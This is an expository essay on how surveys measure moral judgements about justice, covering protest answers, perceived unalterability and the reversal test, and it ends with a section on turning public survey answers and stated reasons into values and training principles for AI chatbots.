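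The treatment of protest and unsure answers mattered much more in Minnesota. Puri, Levers and Pradhananga (2026), in *Economic benefits of aquatic invasive species management in freshwater systems*, asked households whether they would vote for a yearly rise of $20 to $100 in property tax or rent to control invasive species in lakes and rivers. Of 213 people in their general sample, 54 per cent voted for it, 8 per cent voted against it for reasons the researchers accepted, 16 per cent gave protest answers and 22 per cent weren't sure. When the researchers left out the protest and unsure answers, support rose to 87 per cent of the remaining 131 people, and a cautious estimate of the average household's willingness to pay rose from $34.66 to $70.34. They rejected the higher figures as unrepresentative and counted both groups as votes against.

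The rise was inevitable, because the researchers asked for reasons only from people who had voted against the tax or weren't sure. Someone who voted for it to look public-spirited could not be excluded. A filter applied to only one answer will always favour the other. More than half of the protesters also said they would oppose any rise in property tax, whatever it was for. Some may simply dislike paying, but others may think such taxes unjust, which would matter in a moral survey.

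Economists haven't agreed on how to treat protesters. *Willingness to pay for family education and counselling services*, a study of a programme run by nurses, removed people who refused to pay for reasons such as thinking it unfair to ask. *Cognition of agriculture waste and payments for a circular agriculture model*, a study of Chinese farmers, kept the protesters and counted them as willing to pay nothing, because farmers who were willing to pay held similar protest beliefs. *Modelling Zero Bids in Contingent Valuation Surveys* recommends asking everyone who offers nothing for their full reasons, then using a statistical model to correct for the people who are left out. Such a model has to make an assumption about how people's views are related to whether they are left out, and that assumption is hard to check.

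### What it costs to leave people out

Dropping respondents whose reasons seem non-normative can turn a majority into a minority. In an invented example, 550 of 1,000 people agree that it is just for talented people to earn more. Raters flag 200 of the 1,000 because their reasons seem non-normative, and 160 of those 200 had agreed. If the researcher drops the flagged people, 390 of the remaining 800 agree, so agreement falls from 55 to 48.75 per cent.

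The researcher doesn't know what the flagged people think is just, since they answered some other question. Let m be the share of them who would agree on moral grounds. The share of all 1,000 who agree on moral grounds is then

T = (390 + 200m)/1,000.

T is 39 per cent if none of the flagged people would agree, and 59 per cent if all of them would. These are the *bounds* on the true share. Keeping everyone's original answer assumes that m is 80 per cent. Dropping the flagged people and applying the result to the whole public assumes that m is 48.75 per cent, the same as for everyone else. T is above 50 per cent only if m is above 55 per cent.

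| What the researcher does | Share who agree | What she assumes about the flagged people |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps everyone | 55% | Their moral views match their first answers |
| Drops the flagged people | 48.75% | Their moral views are like everyone else's |
| Reports bounds | 39% to 59% | Nothing |
| Asks them again, then reports bounds | 48% to 53% | Their clear second answers are moral views |

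For the last row, suppose the researcher asks the 200 flagged people a follow-up question like those in the first table. Now 150 give a clear moral answer, with 90 agreeing and 60 disagreeing, and 50 remain unclear. The lower bound is (390 + 90)/1,000, or 48%, and the upper bound adds the 50 people who are still unclear, which makes it 53%. The range has shrunk from 20 points to 5, but those who agree could still be either a majority or a minority.

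Dropping people is the worst of these options unless there is good reason to think they resemble the other respondents. Frey and Pirscher's protesters had lower incomes than the rest and were more likely to be women. Asking again is usually the best option, but a respondent who hears "Yes, but is it fair?" may suspect that her first answer was wrong and change it to please the interviewer. The researcher should therefore ask some people who were not flagged the same follow-up question and see how many change their answers.

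The bounds also depend on whether the raters identified everyone who gave a non-normative answer. If they missed 50 such people, the original range could be as wide as 34 to 64 per cent. Sampling error would add about three points at each end. Reporting a narrower range would understate the researcher's uncertainty. The same calculation for the Minnesota households gives a range of 54 to 92 per cent in favour of the tax, depending on how the protesters and the undecided would have voted if they had accepted the question and made up their minds.

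### Whose idea of morality decides

A critic might object that the researcher's own theory of morality decides whose answers count. A researcher who believes that moral truth is independent of opinion will read the reply "Everyone round here thinks so" as a report of the neighbours' opinions. But for people who think that what is right depends on what their culture believes, this kind of fact settles the matter. These people may not be rare, since 36 per cent of the answers to the general questions in Pölzler and Wright's study implied this view. Likewise, "There's no law against it" is a moral reason for someone who thinks that justice consists in keeping to the law. If raters remove all such replies, the public will appear to share the researcher's theory because they have excluded the answers of people who don't.

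A filter for moral judgements can depend on how respondents use a reason, regardless of whether the reason is good. Suppose two people both mention the law when asked about higher earnings, and the researcher then asks them, "Could a law about pay be unjust?" One says that of course it could, and goes on to give her own view of the earnings. The other says no, because justice just is what the law requires. Researchers should count his original answer, even if they think it is mistaken. Earlier research has left such decisions to respondents. Beebe mentions the question of whether abortion and anonymous gifts to charity are moral issues at all. Pölzler and Wright let participants decide which issues were moral by sorting ten statements into moral and non-moral ones, then asked them further questions only about those they considered moral.

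People may also misunderstand the sorting task, as many did when Bush and Moss asked them about objectivity. That is a reason to ask concrete follow-up questions instead of using labels such as "moral" and "non-moral". A researcher who reports every "yes" as a belief about justice, without filtering, is still deciding what the answers mean, and is wrong about the man who was describing markets.

Separating moral judgements from other answers still requires some theory of morality. Suppose a respondent calls the higher earnings just on the grounds that he profits from them. The researcher asks whether they would still be just if others profited and he lost. If he says yes, he holds a principle. If he says no, she will probably class his answer as self-interest, which assumes that a moral view must apply to other people as well as to oneself. Most moral theories accept this, but a strict egoist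 might not. She can publish the result with and without his answer, so that readers can decide whether to count it as a judgement about justice.

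## Judging something acceptable because it seems impossible to change

Of the four invented people who said higher pay for talent is just, one meant only that some people are born lucky and nobody can do anything about it. His answer depends on *perceived unalterability*, a respondent's belief that nobody can change a state of affairs. Such a belief can be true of one thing and false of something closely related. Governments can't decide who is born with a fine voice, but they do decide how heavily to tax singers. Someone who doesn't separate talent from income may think that singers' incomes can't be changed either.

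Believing that something can't be changed can distort a respondent's answer in two ways. In *rationalisation*, the respondent comes to approve of what seems inevitable. In *resignation*, she still disapproves but sees no point in saying so, and ticks "acceptable" to mean only that she puts up with it. Offering the option "unfair but not worth trying to fix" can reveal resignation but not rationalisation, because a respondent who has rationalised sincerely approves.

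Several related ideas are easy to confuse with perceived unalterability.

| Idea | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo bias | Favouring an arrangement because it is the present one | "Leave the school day alone. I'm used to it." |
| System justification | A motive to see one's own society as fair | "This is a decent country, so the rich must have earned it." |
| Adaptive preference | A wish that has adjusted to what the person can get | "I never really wanted to be a singer." |
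| "Ought" implies "can" | The principle that nobody has a duty to do what they are unable to do | "No government could prevent it, so no government is failing in its duty." |

Status quo bias can affect people's views even of things they know they could change tomorrow. The philosopher Jon Elster discussed adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after Aesop's fable about a fox who decides that the grapes she can't reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen similarly argued that people who have long been poor may learn to want little, so their contentment is weak evidence that their lives are going well. Both wrote mainly about what people want for themselves, which can change without their moral judgements changing. For example, a man can stop wanting to be a singer and still think that singers' pay is unjust.

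### Approval of likely and certain outcomes

In *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002) tested whether people like an outcome more when they expect it. In the week before the 2000 American presidential election, they showed 288 people a prediction that supposedly came from experts. Depending on the version, Al Gore or George W. Bush would win by eight or four points, or the two would tie. People then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be for them. Democrats and Republicans rated a candidate higher when he seemed more likely to win, even if he belonged to the other party. However, the Democrats' trend for Bush fell just short of statistical significance. The predictions made no clear difference to the ratings of people who supported neither party.

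An election forecast also shows how popular each candidate is, which may have influenced people, so 203 Stanford students in a second study read instead that the university's trustees put the chance of a change in tuition fees at 20, 50 or 80 per cent. Students rated very large changes, whether rises or cuts, as more desirable when they were more likely. They always preferred cuts to rises, though, so they only disliked a very large rise less when it was more likely. The likelihood of small changes made no difference to their ratings, so people seem to rationalise mainly what matters to them.

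In *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) compared how people react to certain and probable restrictions. They told 76 students that experts recommended lower speed limits in cities. Some students also read that the new limits would definitely come into force, and others that they would probably do so, pending a vote by officials. Compared with students who read only the recommendation, those who expected certain limits favoured them more, and those who expected probable limits favoured them somewhat less. Frequent drivers accounted for both effects. In a second experiment, 258 Americans read about a ban on using phones while driving. They cared less about being able to use a phone at the wheel when the ban was certain, and more when there was even a small chance that officials would reject it. Neither effect appeared when the ban was in India.

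These results don't fit easily with the tuition study, where an 80 per cent chance was enough to make people more favourable. Perhaps people resist an uncertain ban because it threatens their freedom in a way that a rise in fees does not. The groups were also small, with about 25 people each in the speed limit study and 32 in the other.

Laurin later studied real changes. *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018) reports that people in San Francisco rationalised a ban on plastic water bottles more in the days just after it took effect than in the days just before. The same happened with a smoking ban in Ontario and with Donald Trump's presidency. People had little time in those few days to learn whether a policy worked, so experience of its benefits probably doesn't explain the shift.

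This research draws partly on cognitive dissonance theory, which holds that people adjust their attitudes to reduce conflicts among their beliefs and actions. The largest attempt by multiple laboratories to repeat one of the theory's classic experiments has since failed (discussed in Sleegers, 2024, *When replication fails*). That experiment concerned how people justify their own behaviour, so the failure doesn't directly undermine studies of elections and bans, but it does make the explanation for their results less secure.

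None of these studies measured moral judgements. A student who finds a fee rise less undesirable for herself may still think it unfair. The studies make it plausible, but don't show, that people also come to see inevitable arrangements as just.

### From what is common to what is right

People may also approve of an arrangement simply because it is common. Tworek and Cimpian (2016) argue that this tendency to infer "ought" from "is" comes partly from how people explain things. When asked why people give roses on Valentine's Day, most think first of the beauty and sweet smell of roses. They are less likely to think of flower importers, who needed something they could ship in bulk in February. People who explain the custom by what roses are like find it hard to imagine a different one, and giving roses starts to seem right.

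In Tworek and Cimpian's first study, 122 American adults read about six common habits, such as eating pizza and driving to work, and said whether each was good or ought to be so. They also rated 15 explanations that attributed other customs to the nature of the things involved. People who liked these explanations more were more inclined to endorse the habits (a correlation of 0.30). In a replication with 74 people, the correlation was only 0.18 and could have been due to chance. A correlation also can't show which belief came first, so Tworek and Cimpian ran experiments in which they changed the explanations people had in mind. They conclude from their five studies, with 629 adults and children in all, that such explanations encourage people to infer that things ought to be as they are.

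The explanation "talented people earn more because they are talented" can make their higher earnings seem impossible to change. It leaves out recording technology, copyright and taxes, which also affect how much a gifted singer earns and which people could arrange differently. A survey could mention these factors in its introduction, but the drafters would have to be careful, because a list of ways to change an income may sound like an argument for changing it.

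People also infer others' moral views from how others commonly behave. *Normative inference and ethical conservatism*, by Bicchieri, Čellárová and colleagues, describes an earlier study by Bicchieri and Kuang in which people who learned that most others did something good tended to infer that most others also approved of it. They were less ready to infer approval when the behaviour was bad. A respondent might report this belief about others' views (a "normative expectation") instead of her own, or take it as a reason for her own view.

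### Actual inequality and fair pay

*The Status Quo and Perceptions of Fairness* (Kris-Stella Trump, 2013) asked more directly about fairness. In the first experiment, 53 people each lost a word puzzle contest to an opponent who was secretly working with the researcher. The winner got $9 and the loser $1 in one version, and $6 and $4 in the other. Participants then said how they would divide the $10 if they had designed the contest. On average, those who had seen the $9 prize would give the winner $7.77, and the others would give $6.15. The $9 group wanted a smaller gap than the one they had experienced, but a larger gap than the other group wanted, even though they were more likely to call their own payment unfair.

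In three surveys, she asked how much people in various occupations ought to earn, from unskilled factory workers to the heads of large companies. Half of the respondents first saw what these people actually earned. Most had underestimated the gap. The table shows how many times more the best-paid occupation should earn than the worst-paid, according to a typical respondent. The last two rows are calculated from the regression estimates.

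| Survey | People | Saw no earnings | Saw actual earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2012 | 407 | 9.0 | 14.3 |
| Sweden, 2013 | 250 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| United States, 2013, after a neutral paragraph | 589 in both groups | 8.5 | 13.2 |
| United States, 2013, after reading that emigration would become harder | | 8.4 | 20.5 |

The information may have made people think that larger gaps were fair, or it may just have given them a large number to start from. Americans had read that company heads earned about 480 times as much as unskilled workers, while Swedes had read 48 times. A person who has just seen 480 may suggest 14 instead of 9 without feeling any differently about inequality. In both countries, the information didn't change how many people thought that income differences were too large or that the government should reduce them. This suggests that much of the effect was on the numbers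 people chose.

The last survey is the most relevant to whether people accept what they think can't be changed. Its paragraph about emigration didn't mention pay, but was meant to make the country seem harder to leave and so strengthen people's motive to see it as fair. The paragraph made a large difference only to people who had also seen the actual earnings, which the starting number alone can't explain. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about three times in a hundred, so the result needs repeating. The survey also tested the effect of thinking a country is hard to leave, which is different from thinking it can't be changed.

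Trump and White (2018), in *Does Inequality Beget Inequality?*, tested another idea from system justification theory, that inequality itself makes people more motivated to defend the system. They showed 1,020 Americans the same figures for income inequality since 1968, graphed on a scale that made the rise look either steep or slight. Of those who saw the steep graph, 66 per cent agreed that inequality had increased dramatically, compared with 40 per cent of the others. But the steep graph didn't make people defend the system more. It had no significant effect on two measures, and on the third, people who saw it rated American society slightly less fair, by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

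This null result is compatible with the emigration experiment, because a motive to see society as fair could affect how people react to inequality even if inequality doesn't strengthen the motive. But the result counts against the theory that growing inequality automatically makes people more willing to defend it. Trump and White note that inequality might affect people differently if they experience it personally instead of reading about it.

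### Causes that seem fixed

A question can also make something look fixed by suggesting a cause for it. In *Biology, Society, or Choice* (2023), a study of how people interpret explanations of behaviour, Nettle and colleagues argue that biological explanations lead people to expect that the behaviour can't easily change. In *When is health inequality acceptable?*, Bridger, Tufte-Hewett and colleagues, including Nettle, then tested how such beliefs are related to moral views. They told 1,321 people in Britain and the United States that the longest-lived group in their country lived 15 years longer than the shortest-lived. Different people read that the gap was due mainly to income, education, social class, neighbourhood, lifestyle or genetics. Participants found the gap much more acceptable when the cause was genetics or lifestyle.

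People who thought a gap more inevitable also found it more acceptable, and perceived inevitability statistically accounted for part of the difference in acceptability between causes. But Bridger and colleagues varied only the cause, so people may have called a gap inevitable because they didn't mind it. Inevitability also can't explain everything, because people accepted lifestyle differences partly because they result from choices.

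In the second study, people who thought a gap was easy to change found it no less acceptable than others did, but were more likely to say that something should be done about it. Beliefs about inevitability and ease of change were only weakly related, with correlations of −0.09 in the first study and −0.22 in the second. Someone may think that a gap will always exist but that a government could easily make it smaller, or that it could disappear one day but only after a long struggle.

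The talent question contains the phrase "born with greater talent", which suggests a biological cause. This may make the higher earnings seem more natural and so more acceptable. A researcher could test this by changing the phrase to "who happen to have greater talent" for half the sample, though the new wording might also remind people of luck.

### Asking whether it could change

The simplest remedy is to ask people how changeable they think the situation is. Given how weakly the two beliefs were related in the health studies, a survey should use separate questions about inevitability and ease of change, such as:

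1. "Will people born with greater talent always earn more, whatever governments do?"
2. "How easily could a government reduce the difference?"

Bridger and colleagues have shown that people can answer questions like these, but the answers alone can't correct the result. Kay and colleagues cite older studies in which people's ratings of how likely and how desirable an event was correlated at about 0.4 to 0.5 on average. Rationalisation could explain this, but so could wishful thinking, in which people expect what they already want. Likewise, a respondent who approves of high pay for talent may judge it impossible to change because she doesn't want it to change.

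A researcher can therefore ask respondents: "Suppose this difference in earnings could easily be changed. Would the difference be just?" A respondent who called the earnings just only because they seemed inevitable then has a reason to reconsider. The researcher should ask a random half of the sample this question and the other half the ordinary question, without the supposition.

Researchers have experimented with real expectations, as Laurin did with speed limits, and with how easily people could leave their country. But Laurin, Trump and Bridger did not ask people to set aside their beliefs about change for the sake of argument and then judge whether something was just. Using this supposition to correct answers about justice is only a proposal.

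### Testing the correction

In an invented poll of 1,000 people, 600 say the higher earnings are just. Of these, 240 (40 per cent) think change is impossible. When those 240 suppose that change would be easy, half of them switch to "unjust". The share who say "just" therefore falls from 60 to 48 per cent, which is no longer a majority.

This calculation assumes that nobody else would switch. Suppose that 5 per cent of the 400 people who first said "unjust" would switch too, perhaps through ordinary inconsistency. Then 20 people join the "just" side, bringing it to 500, exactly half. A researcher who repeated the question only to people who had accepted the earnings would miss these 20. Comparing two random halves avoids this problem, because everyone in each half answers the same question. With 1,000 people in each half, chance could move the 12-point difference by about four points either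 way.

Even a clear drop from 60 to 48 per cent doesn't show that people had accepted the earnings because they thought change was impossible. They may have taken the word "cheaply" as a hint that change was a good idea, and switched regardless of whether they had thought it possible. A researcher can check this by asking everyone beforehand whether change is possible. In the table, also invented, 300 people in each half think change is impossible and 700 think it is possible. The percentages are the shares who call the earnings just.

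| Belief about change | Ordinary question | Supposition, if unalterability was the reason | Supposition, if it merely hinted at an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 80% | 40% | 68% |
| Possible | 51% | 51% | 39% |
| Everyone | 60% | 48% | 48% |

The total is 48 per cent either way. If perceived unalterability was the reason, only people who thought change impossible should answer differently when asked to suppose it is possible, since the others already believed that. If both groups' answers shift by the same amount, the correction isn't measuring what it is supposed to. Asking whether change is possible may itself put the idea into people's heads, so a researcher could ask that question in an earlier interview.

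### Suppositions that people ignore

Some respondents won't accept the supposition. A man who is sure that higher taxes would drive surgeons abroad may give the same answer as before because he can't take a cheap remedy seriously. The tuition study gives some reason to worry about this. Kay and colleagues asked a separate group of students how likely the fee change was, on a scale from 1 to 9. Students who had read a probability of 20 per cent gave an average of 4.3, and those who had read 80 per cent gave 6.0, a small difference for such different probabilities. The students also thought that fees were much more likely to rise than to fall, although the stated probabilities were the same.

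A survey should therefore ask people afterwards what they had in mind when they answered. If a fifth of the 240 people in the invented poll had ignored the supposition, the 120 who switched would have come from the other 192, a rate of 62.5 per cent. If the people who ignored it would have switched at the same rate, 150 would have switched in all, and the final figure would be 45 per cent instead of 48. But they may have ignored it because they were especially sure of their view, so the researcher should report 45 per cent as an estimate that assumes equal rates of switching.

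The word "cheaply" can also cause problems. A follower of Nozick might say that money can never be taken from talented people "cheaply", because taking it violates their rights. To accept the word, he would have to set aside his main objection. It would be better to state which practical drawbacks are absent: "Suppose a government could make this difference smaller or larger without anyone working less or leaving the country." Respondents can then decide for themselves whether changing the difference would wrong anybody. Mentioning a larger difference also makes it less obvious which answer the researcher might prefer.

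The question should describe change as possible without saying it will happen. Laurin's experiments suggest that people may view a change more favorably if they think it is certain, and resist it if they think it is only probable. Either reaction would distort their answers in a new way.

### The reversal test

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the *reversal test* in 2006 to detect status quo bias. Suppose someone thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity. She is then asked whether it would also be bad to reduce it. If she says yes, she must think that the present amount is about the best possible, and she should be able to explain why. If she can't, there is reason to suspect that she favours the present amount only because it is the present one. Bostrom and Ord applied the test mainly to arguments about enhancing human intelligence.

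For the talent question, a researcher could say that Beth, the more gifted of the two jazz singers, earns 50 per cent more than Amy. The researcher could then ask whether a difference of 25 per cent would be more or less just, and ask the same about 75 per cent. A respondent who calls both less just should explain why 50 per cent is more just. To test whether people are following the number they read, the researcher could set the question in an imaginary country and tell a random half of respondents that the present difference is 30 per cent and the other half that it is 70 per cent. If each half prefers the figure it was given, the two preferences can't both reflect an independent standard of justice.

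Trump's contest resembles this last step because people who had seen a larger prize recommended a larger one. The rest of the test began as a tool for philosophical argument, and using it in a survey about justice is also a proposal. Asking about the two singers would at least keep the question concrete, which may help people who find "a smaller difference" too vague to judge.

Some people can fail the test for good reasons. A follower of Nozick would object to a government reducing or increasing the difference, and would defend a difference of 30 or 70 per cent just as firmly if audiences' free choices had produced it. Others may want to avoid the disruption of any change. The researcher should therefore ask for the explanation that Bostrom and Ord require, and not count everyone who prefers the present difference as biased. The test also gives little evidence of whether people think change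 is possible. A respondent could say that a smaller difference would be more just and still call the present one acceptable because she expects it to last.

### When feasibility is a good reason

The supposition can also change the answers of people who weren't making a mistake. A follower of Rawls may accept the higher earnings because she thinks they act as an incentive that helps the worst off. If she then supposes that a government could reduce them without anyone working less, she may reasonably call them unjust. She has applied the same principle to both situations. Her first answer was a considered judgement about the world as she believes it to be, and it would be wrong to replace it with the second.

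Suppose that in the invented poll, 50 of the 120 people who switched had reasons like hers, and the other 70 had never imagined that things could be different. The share who call the earnings just under present conditions would then be 53 per cent, because only those 70 should be subtracted from the original 600. The 48 per cent figure would still correctly describe what people would think if change were easy. A researcher should report both figures and ask people why they switched, although some may invent a respectable reason for their earlier answer.

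A respondent might also appeal to the principle that "ought" implies "can". He might say that if no government can prevent talented people from earning more, no government has a duty to prevent it. Many philosophers accept the principle, but ordinary people seem less attached to it. In an experiment by Chituc and colleagues (2016), a man had promised to meet a friend but could no longer get there in time. People were more willing to say that he ought to keep the promise if he had deliberately stayed at home than if bad luck had delayed him, so their answers apparently depended more on blame than on ability.

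*Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment* also concludes that commonsense morality rejects the principle, and suggests why it can still seem right. People who want to excuse someone for failing in a duty may deny that there was a duty. Similarly, a survey respondent who doesn't want to blame singers or their audiences might therefore call the higher earnings just. A separate question about whether anyone is to blame would let him excuse them without calling the result just.

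These findings concern the duties of individuals and may not apply to the distribution of income. Even someone who accepts that "ought" implies "can" might call a distribution unjust that nobody has a duty to change, much as people call an incurable disease bad. Others use "unjust" only for what someone could have prevented. For them, whether change is possible is part of the moral question, so a survey that removed the influence of beliefs about what is possible would remove part of their view. Researchers can ask respondents what they mean by "unjust", and whether their judgement of the distribution would change if they learned that those beliefs were wrong.

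## Turning survey answers into values for AI systems

If a user asks a chatbot whether it is just for talented people to earn more, the reply depends on how the developer trained the model. Developers first train a language model to predict text. They then usually show people pairs of replies, ask which they prefer, and adjust the model to give more replies like the preferred ones. These people are often few and unrepresentative, so researchers have tried to use the views of a wider public by turning survey answers into training examples, writing principles based on public input, and checking a company's existing rules against people's views.

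### Training examples from a values survey

In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) made training examples from the Integrated Values Survey, which has asked 156,658 people in 92 countries about their values. They first sorted the survey's 59 groups of questions using a scheme from the psychologist Milton Rokeach.

| Kind of belief | What it concerns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | How people ought to behave, or which goals are worth pursuing | Children should be obedient |
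| Descriptive | What the world is like | The election was rigged |
| Primitive | Basic convictions about oneself and the universe | God exists |

Two researchers independently labelled every group and agreed on 79.7 per cent of them, with a kappa of 0.65. They kept the 35 groups that at least one researcher had called prescriptive. After a second look at the other 24, they kept six more and dropped 18, for a total of 41.

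This removes many questions that aren't about what ought to be done. But it filters only the questions, and people can give a non-normative answer to a prescriptive question. If someone's only reason for saying that children should be obedient is that all the neighbours say so, their answer would still end up in the training data.

Agarwal and colleagues then sampled 100 people from each of 20 countries, matched to the population by sex, age and education. For each person and each group of questions, a language model received the person's answers and demographic details and wrote five examples. Each example contained a question a user might ask, a reply the person would prefer and one they would like less. The researchers put the total at roughly 500,000 examples, although five examples for each of 41 groups and 2,000 people would make 410,000.

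The language model had to support each preferred reply with a strong argument, but fixed-choice answers don't include people's reasons, so it had to make them up. Suppose a respondent thinks higher pay for talent is fair because hospitals need good surgeons. Given only her answer, the language model might write that people own their abilities. A chatbot trained on this example would learn to support her conclusion with a reason that wasn't hers.

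To test the examples, Agarwal and colleagues trained separate versions of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They gave each version 900 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to base bonuses on merit. Another model scored the replies on nine cultural dimensions, and the researchers compared the averages with each country's scores in an older study called GLOBE. Training reduced the average error by between 15.7 per cent (Japan) and 27.7 per cent (India). Telling the original model which country the user came from reduced it by 1.4 to 6.3 per cent, but these reductions could have been due to chance.

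Using real survey answers seems to have helped. In a separate comparison for India, examples based on real answers reduced the error by 18.1 per cent, while the same number of examples based on invented people reduced it by 7.0 per cent. However, GLOBE surveyed middle managers, so a model that matches its scores may not match the views of other people in the country.

The researchers also asked 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan to compare replies from different models and choose the one "more typical of values commonly held" in their country. They chose the trained model's reply over the original model's with a probability of 0.66 overall, although the result for Brazil alone (0.58) was not statistically significant. Someone could call a reply typically Indian and still think it bad advice, but the question suits the researchers' aim of representing countries. The researchers deliberately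 kept answers that justify bribery or give men more right to a job than women, and left it to others to decide how to handle such views.

### Principles from people's reasons

A developer can also write a list of principles, often called a constitution, and have a language model judge replies by them. Those judgements replace some of the human comparisons in training. In Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project of 2023, Americans proposed statements and voted on one another's, and the statements with broad support became principles. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, complain that many of these principles were too vague to guide a reply. One was to choose the response with "the most good qualities".

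*Beyond Preferences* describes a method that starts from the reasons people give. In one of its examples, a user tells a chatbot about a "flurk" in their "glooben", and two replies politely ask what this means. An annotator preferred the longer reply, explaining that the shorter one sounded snarky because it asked the user to rephrase the message in English. A researcher who saw only the choice might conclude that people like detail.

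The method draws on annotators' reasons like this one and on general statements about how AI should behave, which come from a survey called PRISM. It has four steps:

1. A language model rewrites each reason or statement as one or more general principles.
2. Software groups the principles that are similar in meaning.
3. A language model summarises the most central principles in each group.
4. The researchers score the summaries and keep the best five from each source. Principles from annotators' reasons score well if they predict the annotators' choices. Principles from general statements score well if the statements behind them are very similar.

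Fifty-one people compared the resulting ten principles with ten that an earlier method had inferred from annotators' choices alone. Forty-one preferred the new set for themselves, and 40 preferred it for governing AI across the United States.

This doesn't show that the reasons helped, because the new set also had five principles from PRISM that the old set lacked. Those five principles may explain most of the difference. All 70 comments that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the new set, and these themes were far more common in the PRISM statements than in the annotators' reasons. A third set based only on the reasons would have separated the two effects. When another 50 people rated the principles one at a time, the new ones scored no better than the old ones, and slightly lower on fairness.

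The choice of principles changed how models behaved. The researchers trained one copy of the model Mistral-7B on each set and gave both copies 100 hostile prompts. They found harmful or violent suggestions in 11 per cent of replies from the copy trained on the new set and 37 per cent of replies from the other. They recommend that the people affected discuss and ratify such principles before a developer uses them, because the people who supplied the reasons and statements never saw the final list.

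### When the same words hide different views

The PRISM statements also show why similar wording is a poor sign of agreement. PRISM asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to describe in two to five sentences how an AI should always behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) reanalysed the statements in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* and found that truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 per cent, and that no other value reached 25 per cent.

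People meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted claims backed by expert consensus, some wanted to hear all sides and decide for themselves, and others wanted facts that are unpopular or politically incorrect. A chatbot that follows expert consensus on vaccines would satisfy the first group but might seem censored to the third. Software that groups similar statements could easily put all three views under "be factual".

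People disagreed on other matters. Fifteen per cent mentioned whether AI should seem human. Of these, 57 per cent wanted it to, 33 per cent didn't and the rest had mixed feelings. Eleven per cent mentioned limits on what AI may say, and 65 per cent of them were in favour and 23 per cent against. Many people also made exceptions that a choice between two replies can't record, such as allowing an AI to use abusive language only if the user asks for it.

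These figures are rough. Two people who coded the same statements agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.49), and someone who didn't mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe the answers as "top of mind", and the median respondent spent 13 minutes on the whole survey.

People's choices can also differ from what they say they want. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale looked at 50 of PRISM participants' conversations with chatbots. Twelve of the replies made factual claims, and nine of those contained at least one error. In two cases, the user picked the reply with the most mistakes. Training a model on such choices may make it less truthful, although truthfulness is the quality people most often say they want.

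### Voting on which value is wiser

Klingefjord and colleagues asked 500 Americans what a chatbot should consider when it answers a difficult question. They were trying to avoid both vague principles and a simple count of votes. Participants chose one of three questions, which came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, the parent of a boy who won't do his homework, and someone asking which weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used.

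GPT-4 interviewed each participant. If someone began with a slogan, it asked what the slogan was meant to protect, or asked about a time when they had acted on that value. It then wrote a *values card*, which lists what a person who holds the value pays attention to. One card on the abortion question, for example, was about helping the girl make her own choice without imposing any other agenda.

GPT-4 also wrote short stories in which someone moves from one card's value to another's, and participants said whether that person had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first card to the second. This produced a *moral graph* with 85 values and 100 arrows. They ranked the values with PageRank, a method developed for web pages, which gives an arrow more weight if it comes from a highly ranked card.

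The following invented example concerns a singer who asks whether it is fair that a more gifted colleague earns more.

| Card | Majorities judge it wiser than | Share of PageRank score |
|---|---|---|
| Respect effort | – | 12.5% |
| Respect popularity | – | 12.5% |
| Respect what people contribute | Effort; popularity | 34% |
| Respect contribution, but protect the less gifted | Contribution | 41% |

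The contribution card has two arrows pointing to it and the last card has only one, but the last card wins because its arrow comes from the highly ranked contribution card. Nobody compared the last card with the effort card. Ranking the cards with PageRank assumes that if contribution is wiser than effort and the last card is wiser than contribution, then the last card is also wiser than effort. Someone who thinks effort matters most might disagree.

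Klingefjord and colleagues report that 89.1 per cent of participants felt well represented by the process. They also showed people their own card beside one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and 89 per cent thought their card's position was fair. This is encouraging on such divisive topics, but participants were judging only their own card's position, not the whole graph.

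The researchers hoped that relevant experience would count for more as more people took part. As votes came in, the value mentioned most often by women who had considered an abortion rose in the PageRank order but slipped slightly in a simple count. This is weak evidence because it covers only one value on one question.

The stories are the weakest part of the method. GPT-4 wrote them to make each change of value look like a gain in wisdom, so people may have voted for a well-told story. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model could bias the results. They could test this by giving half the participants a story in which the change runs the other way. If majorities approved of the change in both directions, the votes would show little about which value is wiser.

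The agreement on abortion is also narrower than it sounds. People agreed about how to advise a girl in distress, but they could still disagree completely about whether abortion is wrong. The researchers treat "Abortion is murder" as a slogan and look for a more personal value behind it, but for many people it is a considered moral judgement. The researchers also had not yet trained a model on the graph, which is the last stage.

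### Checking a company's rules

OpenAI publishes its rules for how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company compared these rules with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible replies to each and explained the ranking. A reasoning model then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec.

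People agreed with this model about 80 per cent of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. It is hard to know how much of the agreement is due to the rules. OpenAI acknowledges that the reasoning model had learned from data on human preferences, so it might agree with people whatever rules it received. The company could test this by having the model rank the replies without the Model Spec. If agreement stayed near 80 per cent, the figure would show little about the rules.

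OpenAI used the disagreements to draft changes in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, proposed new wording and checked whether it brought the rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the answers and proposed changes, and a model checked whether people's written explanations supported them. OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals, taking into account safety policy and practical limits, and adopted some. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company updated its guidelines on political content but did not adopt proposals to allow tailored political content and erotica.

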